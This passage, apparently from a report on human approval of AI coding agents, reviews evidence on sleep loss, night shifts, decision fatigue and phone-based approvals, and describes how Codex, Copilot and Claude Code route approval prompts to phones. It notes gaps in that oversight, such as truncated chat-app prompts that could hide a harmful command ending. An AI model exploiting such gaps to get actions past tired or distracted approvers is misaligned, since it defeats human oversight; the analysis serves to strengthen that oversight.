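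Turan labelled the 125 actions by hand, and the guard's risk scores came from a real AI model. Three AI-simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk also labelled the actions and agreed only moderately, although they are no substitute for people. The capacity, the rate of decline and the floor were assumed, not measured. Turan says the benefit of sending fewer requests follows from the assumed decline and is not a finding about people.

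The results from Anthropic's testers suggest that the assumed curve greatly overestimates how often fresh reviewers refuse dangerous commands. The testers refused about 17% of them early in a session, which is below the model's 20% minimum for a completely worn-out reviewer. Their refusal rate fell with more prompts, as in the model, but it started much lower.

### How volume and setting might combine

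A bad setting could reduce how many requests a person can handle before their attention fails, which would mean a lower capacity in Turan's model. The table shows the results of the model's formula for a capacity of 25 in a good setting and 10 in a bad one. Both values are invented for illustration.

| Requests already reviewed | Reliability in the good setting | Reliability in the bad setting |
|---|---|---|
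| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 100% | 80% |
| 40 | 70% | 40% |
| 80 | 20% | 20% |

If approvers behave like this, the setting matters most at medium volumes, because people can handle a few requests anywhere and stop checking when there are very many, wherever they are. The New York clinicians are an example of the latter. They accept almost none of their drug warnings, so they can hardly do worse in a noisier room. A team that moved its approvers from phones to desks after they had stopped checking might see no improvement and wrongly conclude that the setting never matters.

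An agent that asks more often can also make the approver's setting worse, because it interrupts more work and leaves less time for each request. The setting can in turn increase the number of requests. On the London ward round, doctors had no time to complete the form that would have stopped the blood-clot alert, so it kept appearing, and some of the extra overrides there may have come from repetition. The effect of repeated requests is also hard to separate from tiredness due to hours awake, because someone who has answered a hundred requests has usually been working for a long time.

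No study here separates the effect of volume from the effect of setting on agent approvals. Anthropic's experiment tracked the number of prompts but reports no differences in device, place or deadline, and neither does Yan's. The browser game mixed the number of commands with time pressure, and the New York records contain nothing about the moment of decision. The best evidence that setting has its own effect is the brain-scanner experiment by Jenkins and colleagues. People made more mistakes during the memory task, and volume can't be the reason because they saw equal numbers of warnings with and without the task. But each person saw few warnings, all within one session.

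To separate the effect of the setting from that of volume in approvals of agent actions, a study would need to randomly assign reviewers to at least two settings and plant bad requests both early and late in each run. If a worse setting lowers detection equally at the fifth request and the fiftieth, its effect adds to that of volume. If it lowers detection more at the fiftieth, the setting is making people tire sooner.

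## Night work, long shifts and being on call

Suppose the shop's developer is on call and the phone wakes them at 3:10 a.m. The agent has found orders with damaged addresses and needs approval to run a repair on the production database. The developer would probably say they were tired, but people use that word for four conditions with different causes and durations.

| Condition | How long it lasts | When an on-call approver has it |
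|---|---|---|
| Lost sleep | Until the person catches up, which can take days | After a broken night, including the next working day |
| The body clock's low point | Typically from about 3 to 5 a.m. | At that hour, even if well rested |
| Grogginess after waking | Usually 15 to 30 minutes, sometimes 2 hours | Whenever a request wakes them |
| Wear from many decisions | In theory, it builds over hours and eases after a break | After a long run of requests |

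At 3:10 a.m. the developer has just woken, is near the body clock's low point and has slept for perhaps four hours, so three of the four factors apply. A colleague on a planned night shift would also be near the low point but wouldn't be groggy from just waking. Someone answering requests at 4 p.m. after a normal night's sleep might only be tired from earlier decisions.

People can lose sleep when they're on call, even if nobody calls. *The Impact of on-Call Work for Partners' Sleep* links this to not knowing whether a call will come or what it will involve, and to worry about missing it. A developer first woken on the fourth night of being on call may already be short of sleep after three nights without a call.

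### Lost sleep

In *Need for Sleep*, Fucci, Scanniello and colleagues (2018) gave 45 final-year computing students in Italy 90 minutes, starting at 9 a.m., to write a program that turns English into Pig Latin, a children's word game. Twenty-three of the students had agreed to stay up the night before, and the other 22 had slept an average of 6.5 hours. The researchers counted how many checks each program passed.

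The rested students' programs passed 28.6% of the checks on average, and the sleepless students' programs passed 14.4% (p = 0.005). The lower figure leaves out eight students whose reaction times suggested they had slept, but including them raises it only to 15.1%. The sleepless students also did less work and followed the set method less closely, though neither difference was significant once the researchers corrected for testing three outcomes.

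The students chose which group to join, and people willing to give up a night's sleep may differ from those who aren't. They also varied in how long they had been awake. The median at 9 a.m. was 18 hours, or since about 3 p.m. the previous day, so many had probably napped or got up late. Writing a program is also a different task from approving an action. Six of the sleepless students recorded no development activity, compared with one of the rested students, whereas an approver can still approve an action without checking it.

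Approvers more often lose a few hours of sleep than a whole night. Fucci and colleagues cite a study that matched the sleep data of more than 31,000 US users of Microsoft products with how fast they typed and clicked in a search engine. One night of less than six hours slowed their reactions by up to 4%, and full recovery from two such nights in a row could take six days. But slower typing doesn't necessarily mean worse judgement.

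Hospitals have tested how long shifts affect judgement by randomly assigning trainee doctors to different schedules. *Effect of reducing interns' work hours on serious medical errors* (Landrigan et al., 2004) studied interns, who are first-year trainee doctors, in intensive care. On the traditional schedule, every other shift lasted 24 hours or more. The alternative had no shifts that long and fewer hours a week. Interns on the traditional schedule made 136.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days, compared with 100.1 on the alternative. They also slept 5.8 hours less a week, according to *Safe limits on work hours for the nursing profession*.

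The schedules differed most in diagnostic errors. Interns on the traditional schedule made 18.6 serious diagnostic errors per 1,000 patient-days, compared with 3.3 on the other schedule, while their medication errors were only about a fifth more common. The trial changed shift length as well as sleep, so lost sleep may not explain the whole difference. Approving an unfamiliar database repair is probably closer to diagnosis than to routine prescribing.

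A later trial had the opposite result. Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues (2020), in *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*, had children's intensive care units try both kinds of schedule. Residents made more serious errors when shifts lasted no more than 16 hours. Each resident also had more patients on that schedule, and HealthDay's *Serious Resident Errors Increase When Extended ICU Shifts Are Cut* (2020) reports that the increase in errors disappeared after the researchers adjusted for patient load. Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers* adds that safety worsened at some sites but not all.

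The adjustment is weaker evidence than the random assignment because units where the workload rose may have differed in other ways. Even with the adjustment, the trial does not clearly show that shorter shifts made patients safer. A company that splits its nights among more approvers could have the same problem if each one becomes responsible for more agents. An approver who takes over at midnight may also inherit tasks that someone else set and never explained.

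### Working at night after a rest

Across several industries, the risk of accidents and injuries is about 1.3 times as high on night shifts as on day shifts, according to *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*. Radiology has some of the best evidence on judgement at night, because senior doctors often re-read scans that a colleague has interpreted.

*Radiologists Make More Errors Interpreting Off-Hours Body CT Studies during Overnight Assignments* (Patel et al., 2020) analysed 10,090 scans that 32 radiologists in advanced training had read outside normal hours. A senior doctor reviewed each one within ten hours, and the researchers counted mistakes that affected the patient's care.

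| When the radiologist read the scan | Scans | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 2,195 | 2.0% |
| First half of a night assignment | 4,537 | 2.5% |
| Second half of a night assignment | 3,358 | 3.7% |

The overall error rate at night was 3.0%, significantly higher than the day rate. That is 50% more errors, but only one extra error per 100 scans. Of the 32 radiologists, 22 did worse at night.

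Patient Safety Solutions notes that every radiologist had at least 11 hours off before an assignment, and Radiology Business' *Radiologists make significantly more mistakes on the night shift* reports that the work was less intense at night. So neither short breaks between shifts nor a heavier workload explains the difference. But people often sleep badly during the day, so some radiologists may still have been short of sleep. The second half of the night is also closer to the body clock's low point and later in the shift, and the study can't separate the two. Night scans may have been harder too.

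Night work seems to affect difficult tasks more than simple ones. Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2023), in *Daytime, evening, and overnight*, compared preliminary reports from a company that reads scans remotely with its client hospitals' final reports on nearly 5.9 million scans. For common types of scan, the rate of major disagreements was 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight. For advanced types, it was 0.15% by day and 0.23% overnight. (The paper also gives a relative risk of 0.57 for common scans by day compared with overnight, which doesn't fit those percentages.) If approvals follow the same pattern, approvers may handle simple requests nearly as well at night as by day, but make more mistakes at night on requests that need analysis.

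Long shifts are a separate problem from night work. *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy* examined 2.9 million scans and other examinations from a similar company and found 4,294 major errors, which peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours of a shift. Shifts with an error averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts.

The difference in volume looks like evidence that busy radiologists are careless, but it would appear even if every examination carried the same small risk. A radiologist who reads more has more chances to make a mistake, so errors turn up mostly in busy shifts. If the risk per examination is constant, the average size of a shift with an error is

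mean + (standard deviation)² ÷ mean = 67.6 + 60.2² ÷ 67.6 ≈ 121

where the mean and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, describe the number of examinations in all shifts. The observed figure was 119, so the comparison gives no sign that busy shifts raised the risk per examination. The late peak is harder to explain this way, though it would also depend on when in a shift radiologists read the most. Anyone counting bad sign-offs by hour or by shift needs to divide them by the number of requests.

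Some studies find no night effect. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, senior doctors at one hospital corrected slightly fewer reports from the night than from the day, but the difference could be chance. The junior radiologists there wrote 20 reports an hour at night and 26 by day, and had 24 hours' rest before each night shift. *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* (Huhtanen and colleagues, 2023) also found no significant difference between shifts, but its 1,006 X-rays included only 99 errors, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

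Tired people may protect their accuracy by slowing down. AuntMinnie's *Night shifts take a toll on radiologist performance* describes an experiment in which 12 radiologists spent 45% longer on each case after an overnight shift than after a normal working day. If an approval request expires after two minutes, a tired approver can't take the extra time.

### Drug alerts by the hour

Dexheimer, Kirkendall and colleagues (2017), in *The Effects of Medication Alerts on Prescriber Response in a Pediatric Hospital*, analysed 562,799 drug alerts at a children's hospital over two years. If people simply paid less attention at night, they should have overridden more alerts then. Instead, staff were most likely to change or cancel an order around midnight and least likely at 7 a.m. (The abstract puts the peak at 2 a.m.)

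The researchers suggest that staff write many orders in batches on morning rounds and are short of time. If so, the lack of other work at midnight outweighed any effect of the hour. But some night staff may be finishing a long shift at 7 a.m., so tiredness could partly explain the low point.

Nobody checked which alerts warranted a response, and a tired doctor might cancel a sound order because an alert looked worrying. The study is still a good reason not to assume that every approver becomes more permissive at night.

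### The first minutes after waking

The radiologists and most of the hospital staff in these studies were already awake. An on-call approver may be asleep when the request arrives, and then has to cope with sleep inertia, a temporary loss of alertness and mental ability after waking.

*Exercising Caution Upon Waking* says that sleep inertia impairs memory, attention, reasoning and decision making. It usually passes within 15 to 30 minutes, although some studies found that performance took two hours to settle. *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings* says that it is worst immediately after waking, and more severe when people have already lost sleep, wake from deep sleep or wake at the body clock's low point. That low point is typically between 3 and 5 a.m. for someone who normally sleeps from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m.

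*Morning Sleep Inertia in Alertness and Performance* (Santhi, Groeger and colleagues, 2013) reports a laboratory experiment that tested 11 people's reaction time, working memory and addition before bed and repeatedly for four hours after they woke. They did worse on all the tests immediately after waking. The experiment was small, but each person took part four times and served as their own comparison. Participants woke in the morning, when sleep inertia should be milder than at 3 a.m.

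Sleep inertia is a problem for approvals because a sign-off takes so little time. A developer who wakes at 3:10 and answers at 3:12 decides while the inertia is at its worst, whereas most of it has usually gone by 3:40. An engineer who has to investigate a fault before acting may recover in the process, but an approver who gets a finished proposal can act before recovering.

People also differ in how sleepy they feel after waking. Lundholm, Honn and colleagues (2021) treated this as a lasting personal trait in *Trait Interindividual Differences in the Magnitude of Subjective Sleepiness from Sleep Inertia*, a study of 20 healthy adults who each went 36 hours without sleep on three occasions. Because this is a measure of feeling, it doesn't show that the people who felt sleepiest made the worst decisions.

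### The dispute over decision fatigue

Decision fatigue is the idea that making decisions is itself tiring. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions*, define it as a gradual shift towards decisions that take less mental effort. If the effect is real and strong, approvers' decisions should get worse over an ordinary working day, even after a full night's sleep.

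The best-known evidence is Danziger and colleagues' (2011) study of Israeli parole hearings. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% to nearly zero during each session, then returned to about 65% after a food break. Tired judges may have fallen back on the safe answer, which was to refuse parole. Differences between the prisoners couldn't explain the pattern if the order of the cases was random.

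Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied the same year that the order of cases wasn't random. The parole boards tried to finish the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who were less likely to win, usually went last. Glöckner (2016) showed in simulations that sensible planning by judges could also produce part of the drop. Favourable rulings took longer, so if a judge avoided starting a long case just before lunch, most of the cases heard then would end in refusal. Fatigue may still have some effect, but these objections make the drop from 65% to nearly zero a poor guide to its size.

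Baer and Schnall (2021) studied 26,501 loan decisions at a bank and found that credit officers approved fewer applications in the middle of the day than earlier or later. They interpreted this as tired officers choosing the default, which was to reject. But the applications that officers handle at midday may differ from those they handle at other times, which could also explain the result.

*An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, 13 of them on health care, five on finance and two on courts. In one of the finance studies, which used 605,835 earnings forecasts, analysts were less accurate when they had already issued many that day. That study at least measured whether the decisions were right, but days with many forecasts may also be days with unusual news.

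Another weakness is that almost any change during the day can count as decision fatigue. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites studies in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics as a shift went on and more opioids by the end of the day, and treats prescribing as the easy option. For the parole judges, the easy option was to say no. The theory would therefore fit an approver who became either more permissive or stricter in the afternoon.

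To avoid this problem, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, fixed their predictions and methods before seeing the data. They studied 231,076 recorded cases from 174 nurses on a Swedish medical advice line. The nurses rate how urgently each caller needs to see someone in person. The researchers predicted that tired nurses would fall back on the rating they usually gave for that kind of problem, and would rate callers as more urgent.

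The main test compared nurses on two shifts that overlapped in the early afternoon. Those on the morning shift had worked an average of 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked 0.6 hours and taken about four. Both groups received calls from the same queue in a nearly random order. A second test compared calls just before and just after a break.

| Comparison | Odds of giving the usual rating | Change in average urgency (in standard deviations) |
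|---|---|---|
| Late in a shift compared with early | 1.07 times (0.94 to 1.20) | +0.05 (−0.002 to 0.102) |
| Before a break compared with after | 0.91 times (0.77 to 1.06) | −0.04 (−0.103 to 0.020) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals, the values that remain plausible given the data. Andersson and colleagues conclude that the data were more than 22 times as likely if there was no effect as if the predicted effect existed.

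The factor of 22 probably overstates the case against decision fatigue. The statistical model treated enormous effects as plausible in advance, which favors "no effect" whenever the real effect is small. The late-shift rise in urgency would have been significant in a conventional one-sided test, at about p = 0.03. The credible intervals are a better guide, and they include only small effects. The two tests also used fewer than 14,000 of the cases, though that was enough to detect an effect half the size of one that an earlier study of surgeons reported.

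Andersson and colleagues also found that nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m., 19.3% at around 6 p.m. and 21.1% at around midnight. This rise may reflect a change in who calls rather than growing fatigue, since people with minor problems may wait until morning to call, and other clinics are closed at night.

A more recent study, *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* (Viswanadham, Jones and colleagues, 2026), analysed 2.85 million alerts in New York primary care and did find that clinicians were slightly less likely to act on alerts later in the working day, with a ratio of 0.972. If that applies to each hour, the odds of acting on an alert fall by about a quarter over ten hours. Clinicians often run late by the afternoon, and the study can't separate decision fatigue from time pressure.

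The Swedish result doesn't prove that approvers stay equally careful all day. The researchers didn't check whether the nurses' ratings were correct. Nurses also have to talk to each caller and use software that guides the questions, while an approver can answer without doing either. The decline Anthropic measured over 50 or more prompts involved repeated, mostly harmless requests, which may dull attention in a way that varied phone calls don't. On present evidence, requests at 4 a.m. and long runs of similar prompts are more of a concern than an approver's sixth hour at work.

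### On-call engineers and incidents at night

Much of the evidence about tiredness at work is self-reported. Fucci and colleagues cite a survey of 311 software developers in which respondents named sleepiness as one of the main causes of mental fatigue. The survey doesn't measure how many more mistakes developers make when tired.

Surveys of doctors cover mistakes more directly. Among 661 medical residents in *Multivariate analysis of the impact of sleep and working hours*, those who worked more than six on-call shifts a month had 1.87 times the odds of reporting a medical error, and those who slept less than six hours on working days had 1.66 times the odds. *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures* collected similar reports every month from interns across the United States. Exhausted doctors may be more likely to remember their mistakes,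 or may not notice them, so these figures could be too high or too low. Doctors who work more shifts also have more chances to make a mistake.

On the evening of 31 January 2017, an engineer at the code-hosting company GitLab was trying to fix the copying of data from the live database to a spare server. According to the company's public review, the engineer had planned to stop at about 11 p.m. because it was getting late, but stayed on when the copying failed. The engineer then deleted a data folder on what they believed was the spare server. A second or two later they realised it was the live one and stopped the command, but only about 4.5 of roughly 300 gigabytes remained.

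The late hour may have contributed, but so may frustration and the two servers' nearly identical names. A rested engineer could have made the same mistake. Reviews like this one cover only incidents that went badly, so they can't show whether night work makes such mistakes more likely.

The engineer chose the command rather than approving it, but an approver could easily make the same error. A request to delete the data folder on a named server looks routine if the approver assumes that server is the spare. A half-awake approver who remembers that the spare needs repairing may misread the server's name as the spare's.

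GitLab's recovery was slow because the regular backups had been failing and the warning emails hadn't arrived. The company restored a copy that the same engineer happened to have made about six hours before the deletion. The site was down for about 18 hours, and users lost roughly six hours of changes to projects, comments and accounts. A working backup would have made the same mistake much less damaging. The most useful thing the shop's developer can check before approving the repair at 3:10 a.m. is whether the team has a recent backup and knows how to restore it.

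## Phone or computer, home or office

The developer woken at 3:10 a.m. will probably answer on the phone that woke them. In 2026, several makers of coding agents added phone approval to their products, so an approver no longer has to be near the computer where the agent is working.

### What reaches the phone

OpenAI added its coding agent to the ChatGPT phone app on 14 May. OpenAI's *Work with Codex from anywhere* (2026) describes a developer who starts a bug investigation while waiting for coffee and approves the agent's next steps by phone. In another example, the agent finds two approaches while its user is commuting, and the user picks one. Axios' *OpenAI brings codex to your phone* (2026) suggests approving the final output in a coffee shop "over your matcha". These examples are meant to show convenience, but they also describe people whose attention is divided.

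GitHub made the same ability generally available that month (*Remote control for Copilot CLI sessions now generally available*). Anthropic lets Claude Code users connect to a session through the Claude app or have approval requests forwarded to a chat app such as Telegram.

| Route | What reaches the phone | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Codex in the ChatGPT app | Approval requests, terminal output, screenshots, test results and changes to files | The working environment, which stays on the computer |
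| Copilot CLI in GitHub's app | The session's output, plans, and requests to use a tool, file path or web address | Typed commands such as the one that allows everything |
| Claude Code in the Claude app | The conversation, changes to files and tasks running in the background | Some terminal commands, and the option to bypass permission checks |
| Claude Code through a chat app | A description of the action and its input | The rest of the session, and the middle of very long inputs |

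Approvers see the least when they use a chat app. According to Anthropic's *Channels reference*, Claude Code forwards each part of the input in full if it has up to 3,500 characters, or roughly 580 English words. For longer parts, it sends the beginning and the end, with a marker giving the number of characters left out. Older versions cut the whole input to 200 characters, about 33 words, so a long command with a harmless opening could hide a harmful ending. The current version could still hide harmful text in the middle of a long part, although the marker warns the approver that text is missing. Claude Code also reduces every run of spaces and line breaks to a single space, so a script arrives as one block of text.

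The shop's migration request is only one line, so it would pass through all of this unchanged. A developer using the Codex or Claude app could open the changed files and find the instruction that deletes the old column, but that takes extra taps. No route would show whether last night's backup worked unless the agent had checked and reported it.

In *Mastering Codex Remote for engineering*, OpenAI's guide to the feature, Ricouard (2026) says that a phone doesn't replace a large monitor for deep code reading, but argues for phone approval because many reviews are waiting on only one or two decisions. For a command whose effect is unclear, Ricouard recommends approving it only once, or denying it and asking Codex to explain. Users can also open a side conversation and ask what to verify before approving. This may help someone away from their desk, but it isn't an independent check because the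 answer comes from the same agent that proposed the command.

### How a phone could change the decision

The most obvious difference is that less text fits on a phone screen. A script that copies addresses out of a column and then deletes the column might fit on one computer screen but take several on a phone. By the time the developer reviewing it on a phone reaches the deletion, the copying step has scrolled out of sight, so the developer has to remember that step to check whether it copies everything the deletion removes.

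Comparing the request with anything outside it is harder still, and some people won't do it at all. A phone usually shows the request, the script and the backup log one at a time, and the developer may need a different app for each. In the brain-scanner experiment by Jenkins and colleagues, people answered much worse when they were also holding something in memory.

Answering an approval request on a phone takes only a tap. Codex may let the user approve an action once, for the current chat, or more broadly, so a careless tap can approve actions the agent hasn't proposed yet. Typing a reason for refusing is slower on a phone than on a computer, which probably widens the gap in effort between approving and refusing.

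Notifications affect when people answer. Since July, GitHub (2026) has shown a session's status on the phone's screen, including whether the agent is waiting for input. Tapping it opens the session's log, so the approver at least sees the agent's recent work before answering. Claude Code can also notify the user's phone when it needs permission. According to Anthropic's *Remote Control*, it doesn't send these notifications while the user is typing in the terminal or has it in focus, so they reach people mostly when they have turned to something else.

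Whatever else the approver is doing may matter more than the phone. Someone using a phone at a quiet desk has a small screen but no distractions, while someone using a laptop on a crowded train has a larger screen and many distractions. If distraction causes most of the mistakes, a better phone app won't prevent them, and if the small screen causes them, finding a quiet place won't help much.

Approvals on a phone don't have to be rushed. Claude Code keeps a permission prompt open until someone answers it, whereas some of its other prompts close after five minutes by default. If the task can wait, a developer on a train can answer the permission prompt after reaching the office.

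### Why random assignment matters

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people judge the same agent requests better on a computer than on a phone. The evidence about devices comes from other tasks, and much of it has a basic weakness because people choose when to use their phones.

Comparing detection rates by device can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose the developer catches 80% of obviously harmful requests and 40% of well-hidden ones on either device. They answer simple requests on the phone and save complicated ones for the desk, so 80% of the harmful requests they see on the phone are obvious, compared with 20% at the desk. They would then catch 72% of harmful requests on the phone and 48% at the desk, even though the device makes no difference. If they used the phone mainly at night, it could instead look far worse than the desk.

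Randomly assigning people to a phone or a computer removes this problem, because the two groups should be alike and face the same tasks. An experiment in a quiet laboratory tests only the effect of the device. If participants take part wherever they happen to be, the experiment also includes some of the noise and company of ordinary phone use.

### Reading and reasoning on a small screen

People understand slightly less, on average, when they read on handheld devices than on paper. In *Reading on a smartphone affects sigh generation, brain activity, and comprehension*, participants read passages from two novels, one on a smartphone and one on paper, with no time limit. They scored lower on comprehension after reading on the phone, although they spent about as long reading. But an approver who isn't using a phone is normally using a computer rather than paper, and computers may share some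 of the phone's disadvantages.

A small direct comparison found no disadvantage for phones. The *Boston cognitive assessment (BOCA)* study had 22 people take an at-home test of mental abilities on both a smartphone and a larger screen (a computer or an iPad), in random order. Scores averaged 0.82 points higher on the phone, with a margin of error from about 0.3 points lower to 1.9 points higher, so a large phone disadvantage is unlikely. However, the test was meant to work on a phone, and nobody had to look anything up elsewhere.

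The approver's device may matter only when the decision is difficult. In *How is mobile task performance different?*, Ilany-Tzur and Fink (2023) ran two experiments comparing phone and computer users on tasks that required thinking. Phone users were less accurate on mentally demanding tasks and about equally accurate on easy ones. The tasks required no searching, so the usual explanation that information is harder to find on a small screen doesn't apply. Ilany-Tzur and Fink suggest that people are inclined to process information differently on a phone. If so, an approver might safely use a phone to answer a request to read one more file but not to judge a migration, even if the whole script were easy to read.

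The study with the clearest lesson for designers separated the size of the screen from the amount of information on it. Papismedov and Fink (2019), in *Do Consumers Make Less Accurate Decisions When They Use Mobiles?*, had 130 engineering students choose hotel rooms on a website. The researchers randomly assigned each student to a phone or a computer. Every student then made two choices:

- With the computer layout, the main page listed 11 hotels and eight facts about each, such as the price, the cleanliness score and whether breakfast was included.
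- With the phone layout, the main page gave only the price, the distance from the centre and the number of stars. To see the other five facts, students had to open each hotel's own page.

Both layouts appeared on both devices. Students had said beforehand how much each fact mattered to them, so the researchers could measure how well each student's choice matched those preferences.

Students made less accurate choices with the phone layout, but using an actual phone made no measurable difference. The phone layout left some information off the main page, and this was enough to lower accuracy even though the information was only a tap away. In a second experiment, the phone layout lowered accuracy less when the facts on the main page were more useful to the person choosing.

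The layout result is more reliable than the device result. Each student tried both layouts but only one device, so the experiment could have missed a small effect of the device. Students in the phone group also used their own phones, which they knew well, while the others used a laboratory computer. Choosing a hotel may not be demanding enough to produce the difference that Ilany-Tzur and Fink found.

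An approval request that says only "run migration 42 on the production database" leaves out the script, like a hotel list that leaves out the facts the guest cares about most. The approver can open the script with a tap, but on this evidence some people will decide without reading it. The same would be true on a computer if the program showed the same short request. A phone makes the problem more likely because designers have to leave something out.

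### Spotting fraudulent messages

Approving an agent's action is more like judging a suspicious email than like choosing a hotel. With both emails and agents, someone else proposes an action, most proposals are harmless, and one tap can do damage. The results for email are mixed.

In November 2022, Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues helped a large organisation send a test phishing email to 12,639 staff addresses (*What You See is Not What You Get*, 2023). The email contained a link to release a message that was supposedly being held. A random third of recipients saw the link's true address, a third saw a button, and a third saw linked text. A computer user can reveal a hidden address by moving the mouse over the link, while a phone user has to press and hold.

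| How the link appeared | Clicked on a computer | Clicked on a mobile device |
|---|---|---|
| True address visible | 13 of 163 (8.0%) | 18 of 233 (7.7%) |
| Button | 15 of 138 (10.9%) | 47 of 233 (20.2%) |
| Linked text | 60 of 325 (18.5%) | 70 of 260 (26.9%) |

Mobile users were more likely to click than computer users when the address was hidden, but the device made no difference when the address was in plain sight. This pattern seems to strongly support the idea that phones do harm when checking takes an extra step.

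This finding is open to doubt, though, because the researchers randomised the type of link but not the device. They also moved users of one common computer email program into the linked-text group, because the program displayed the button as linked text. This undid part of the randomisation for computers.

The largest problem is that the researchers couldn't identify the device in 1,262 of the 2,614 cases, mostly because of the privacy protections in Apple's email program. Only 4.9% of this group clicked, compared with 14.1% for known computers and 18.6% for known mobile devices. If the unidentified devices were all phones and tablets, the mobile rate would fall to about 9.9% and the result would reverse. If they were all computers, the gap between the higher mobile rate and the computer rate would more than double.

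The published version, *A Large-Scale Study of Device and Link Presentation in Email Phishing Susceptibility* (2024), reports no significant difference between mobile devices and computers, so the earlier device result is best treated as unconfirmed. The link's appearance had a clearer effect, and people clicked more often when linked text hid the address. This happened even in a pilot with the organisation's own IT staff. Of the 79 people who opened the version with the true address, 3 clicked, compared with 11 of 56 when the same link was disguised as a familiar internal address.

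Other research found that phone users were less likely to fall for phishing. *Slow the scroll* (Tutella, 2024) describes two experiments by Mengqi Liao and colleagues in which people used their own devices in their usual surroundings. In the first, 116 people reviewed emails and tricky pictures, and the main difference was that phone users worked faster. In the second, 241 students read misleading news items and phishing emails. Phone users were less vigilant about the misleading news, especially if they used their phones out of habit, but computer users were more likely to click the phishing links.

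Liao suggests that clicking a link is easier on a computer, where it opens in another tab, than on a phone, where it means switching apps. Co-author S. Shyam Sundar similarly says that phone users would have to "go from one app to another" to find out more. On this account, the extra effort stops phone users from checking a dubious story and also from following a dubious link. With an approval request, the effort discourages only the safeguard, because the approver has to open other screens to check the migration but not to approve it.

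Tutella doesn't say in the summary whether the researchers assigned the devices at random. Ilany-Tzur and Fink assigned them at random in *Device and risk-avoidance behavior in the context of cybersecurity phishing attacks* (2025). They told online workers which device to use for a picture-labelling job, and the website verified that they used it. After the last picture, a pop-up unrelated to the job asked them to click a link. Some of the web addresses looked risky and others fairly safe, according to ratings from 30 other people.

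With the safer-looking links, phone users' odds of avoiding the click were 2.67 times those of computer users in the first experiment (257 people) and 4.43 times in the second (256 people). At the smaller ratio, if 60% of computer users avoided the link, about 80% of phone users would. With the riskier-looking links, neither experiment found a significant difference. In the first, the odds were nearly the same on both devices (a ratio of about 1.07).

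Ilany-Tzur and Fink attribute this to the difficulty of judging a link on a phone. When people can't easily tell whether a link is risky, they avoid it, whereas computer users feel able to judge and take more chances. The evidence is stronger for the difference in overall caution than for the contrast between the two kinds of link, because the test of that contrast did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance in either experiment.

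If approvers behaved the same way, using a phone might raise the false refusal rate without improving the detection rate. But in these experiments, avoiding the link meant ignoring a pop-up unrelated to the job, and workers lost nothing by doing so. Ignoring an agent stalls work the approver wants finished. A cautious phone user might wait to answer until they get to a computer, which would be the best outcome for an unclear migration, or might approve the request to get the agent moving.

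The same paper analysed about half a million web requests from 30 home networks over one week in 2020. Requests from phones had about four times the odds of going to a safe address as requests from computers. People chose which device to use, and they probably use phones and computers for different sites, so this is much weaker evidence than the experiments.

### Surveys and trading

Companies that run online surveys have long worried that people answer carelessly on their phones. Antoun, Couper and Conrad (2017) tested this in *Effects of Mobile versus PC Web on Survey Response Quality* by asking members of a Dutch research panel to complete one survey on a phone and another on a computer, in random order. Answer quality was broadly similar on the two devices. Most survey questions fit on a phone screen and ask people about themselves, so people can usually answer without consulting another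 source. The result supports the view that a phone does little harm when everything needed for the answer is on the screen.

The evidence from trading is less reassuring. *Smart(Phone) Investing?* (Kalda, Loos and colleagues, 2021) used records from two German banks to compare trades that the same investor made in the same month on different devices. On smartphones, investors bought more risky and lottery-like assets and were more inclined to chase past returns. Because each investor is compared with themselves, the difference can't be explained by phone traders being more reckless people, but investors may reach for the phone when they already feel like gambling. The hours at which people traded by phone explained part of the difference, and screen size didn't seem to drive it, which suggests that the circumstances in which people use phones matter.

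### Login prompts that people approved by mistake

Security teams have years of experience with yes-or-no requests on phones. When an employee enters a password, many companies send a prompt to the employee's phone asking them to approve the login. An attacker who has stolen the password can trigger the same prompt repeatedly until the employee approves it, whether to make the prompts stop, by mistake or because they assume the system is faulty.

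This happened to an Uber contractor in September 2022. According to Uber, the attacker repeatedly tried to log in, and the contractor at first didn't approve the prompts but eventually accepted one. The contractor only had to ask themselves whether they were logging in, not read a script or look at a backup. The detection rate per request would have looked good until the last prompt, but a person who refuses nine prompts and accepts the tenth has still let the attacker in.

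Many companies responded with number matching, in which the login screen displays a number that the employee has to type into the phone. An employee who didn't start the login doesn't see the number, so they can no longer let an attacker in with a reflexive tap. Microsoft made this compulsory for the prompts in its Authenticator app in 2023. Number matching doesn't stop an attacker who phones the employee, poses as technical support and reads out the number.

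In Claude Code's chat-app route, the approver has to reply "yes" or "no" followed by a five-letter code. The code ties the answer to one request, and typing it takes a little longer than a tap. Because it arrives in the same message as the request, an approver can copy it without reading anything else. Number matching looks similar, but it works because the answer requires information from somewhere else. An equivalent for the shop's migration would be asking which column the script deletes, which the developer could answer only after opening the script.

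Number matching also solves a different problem, which is confirming that the person approving a login is the one who started it. With an agent, the approver usually did start the task and has to judge whether a particular action is wise. Fingerprint and face checks also only confirm who is approving. Anthropic offers an optional setting that requires a registered device and a sign-in within the past 18 hours, which users can renew with their face or fingerprint. This helps if someone steals the developer's phone, but it doesn't show whether the developer has read the request.

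### Home and office

Place can affect an approver even if the device stays the same. At home, the developer may have fewer interruptions from colleagues and more from family. None of the agent-approval experiments described so far compares approvers in different places, so the evidence again comes from other research.

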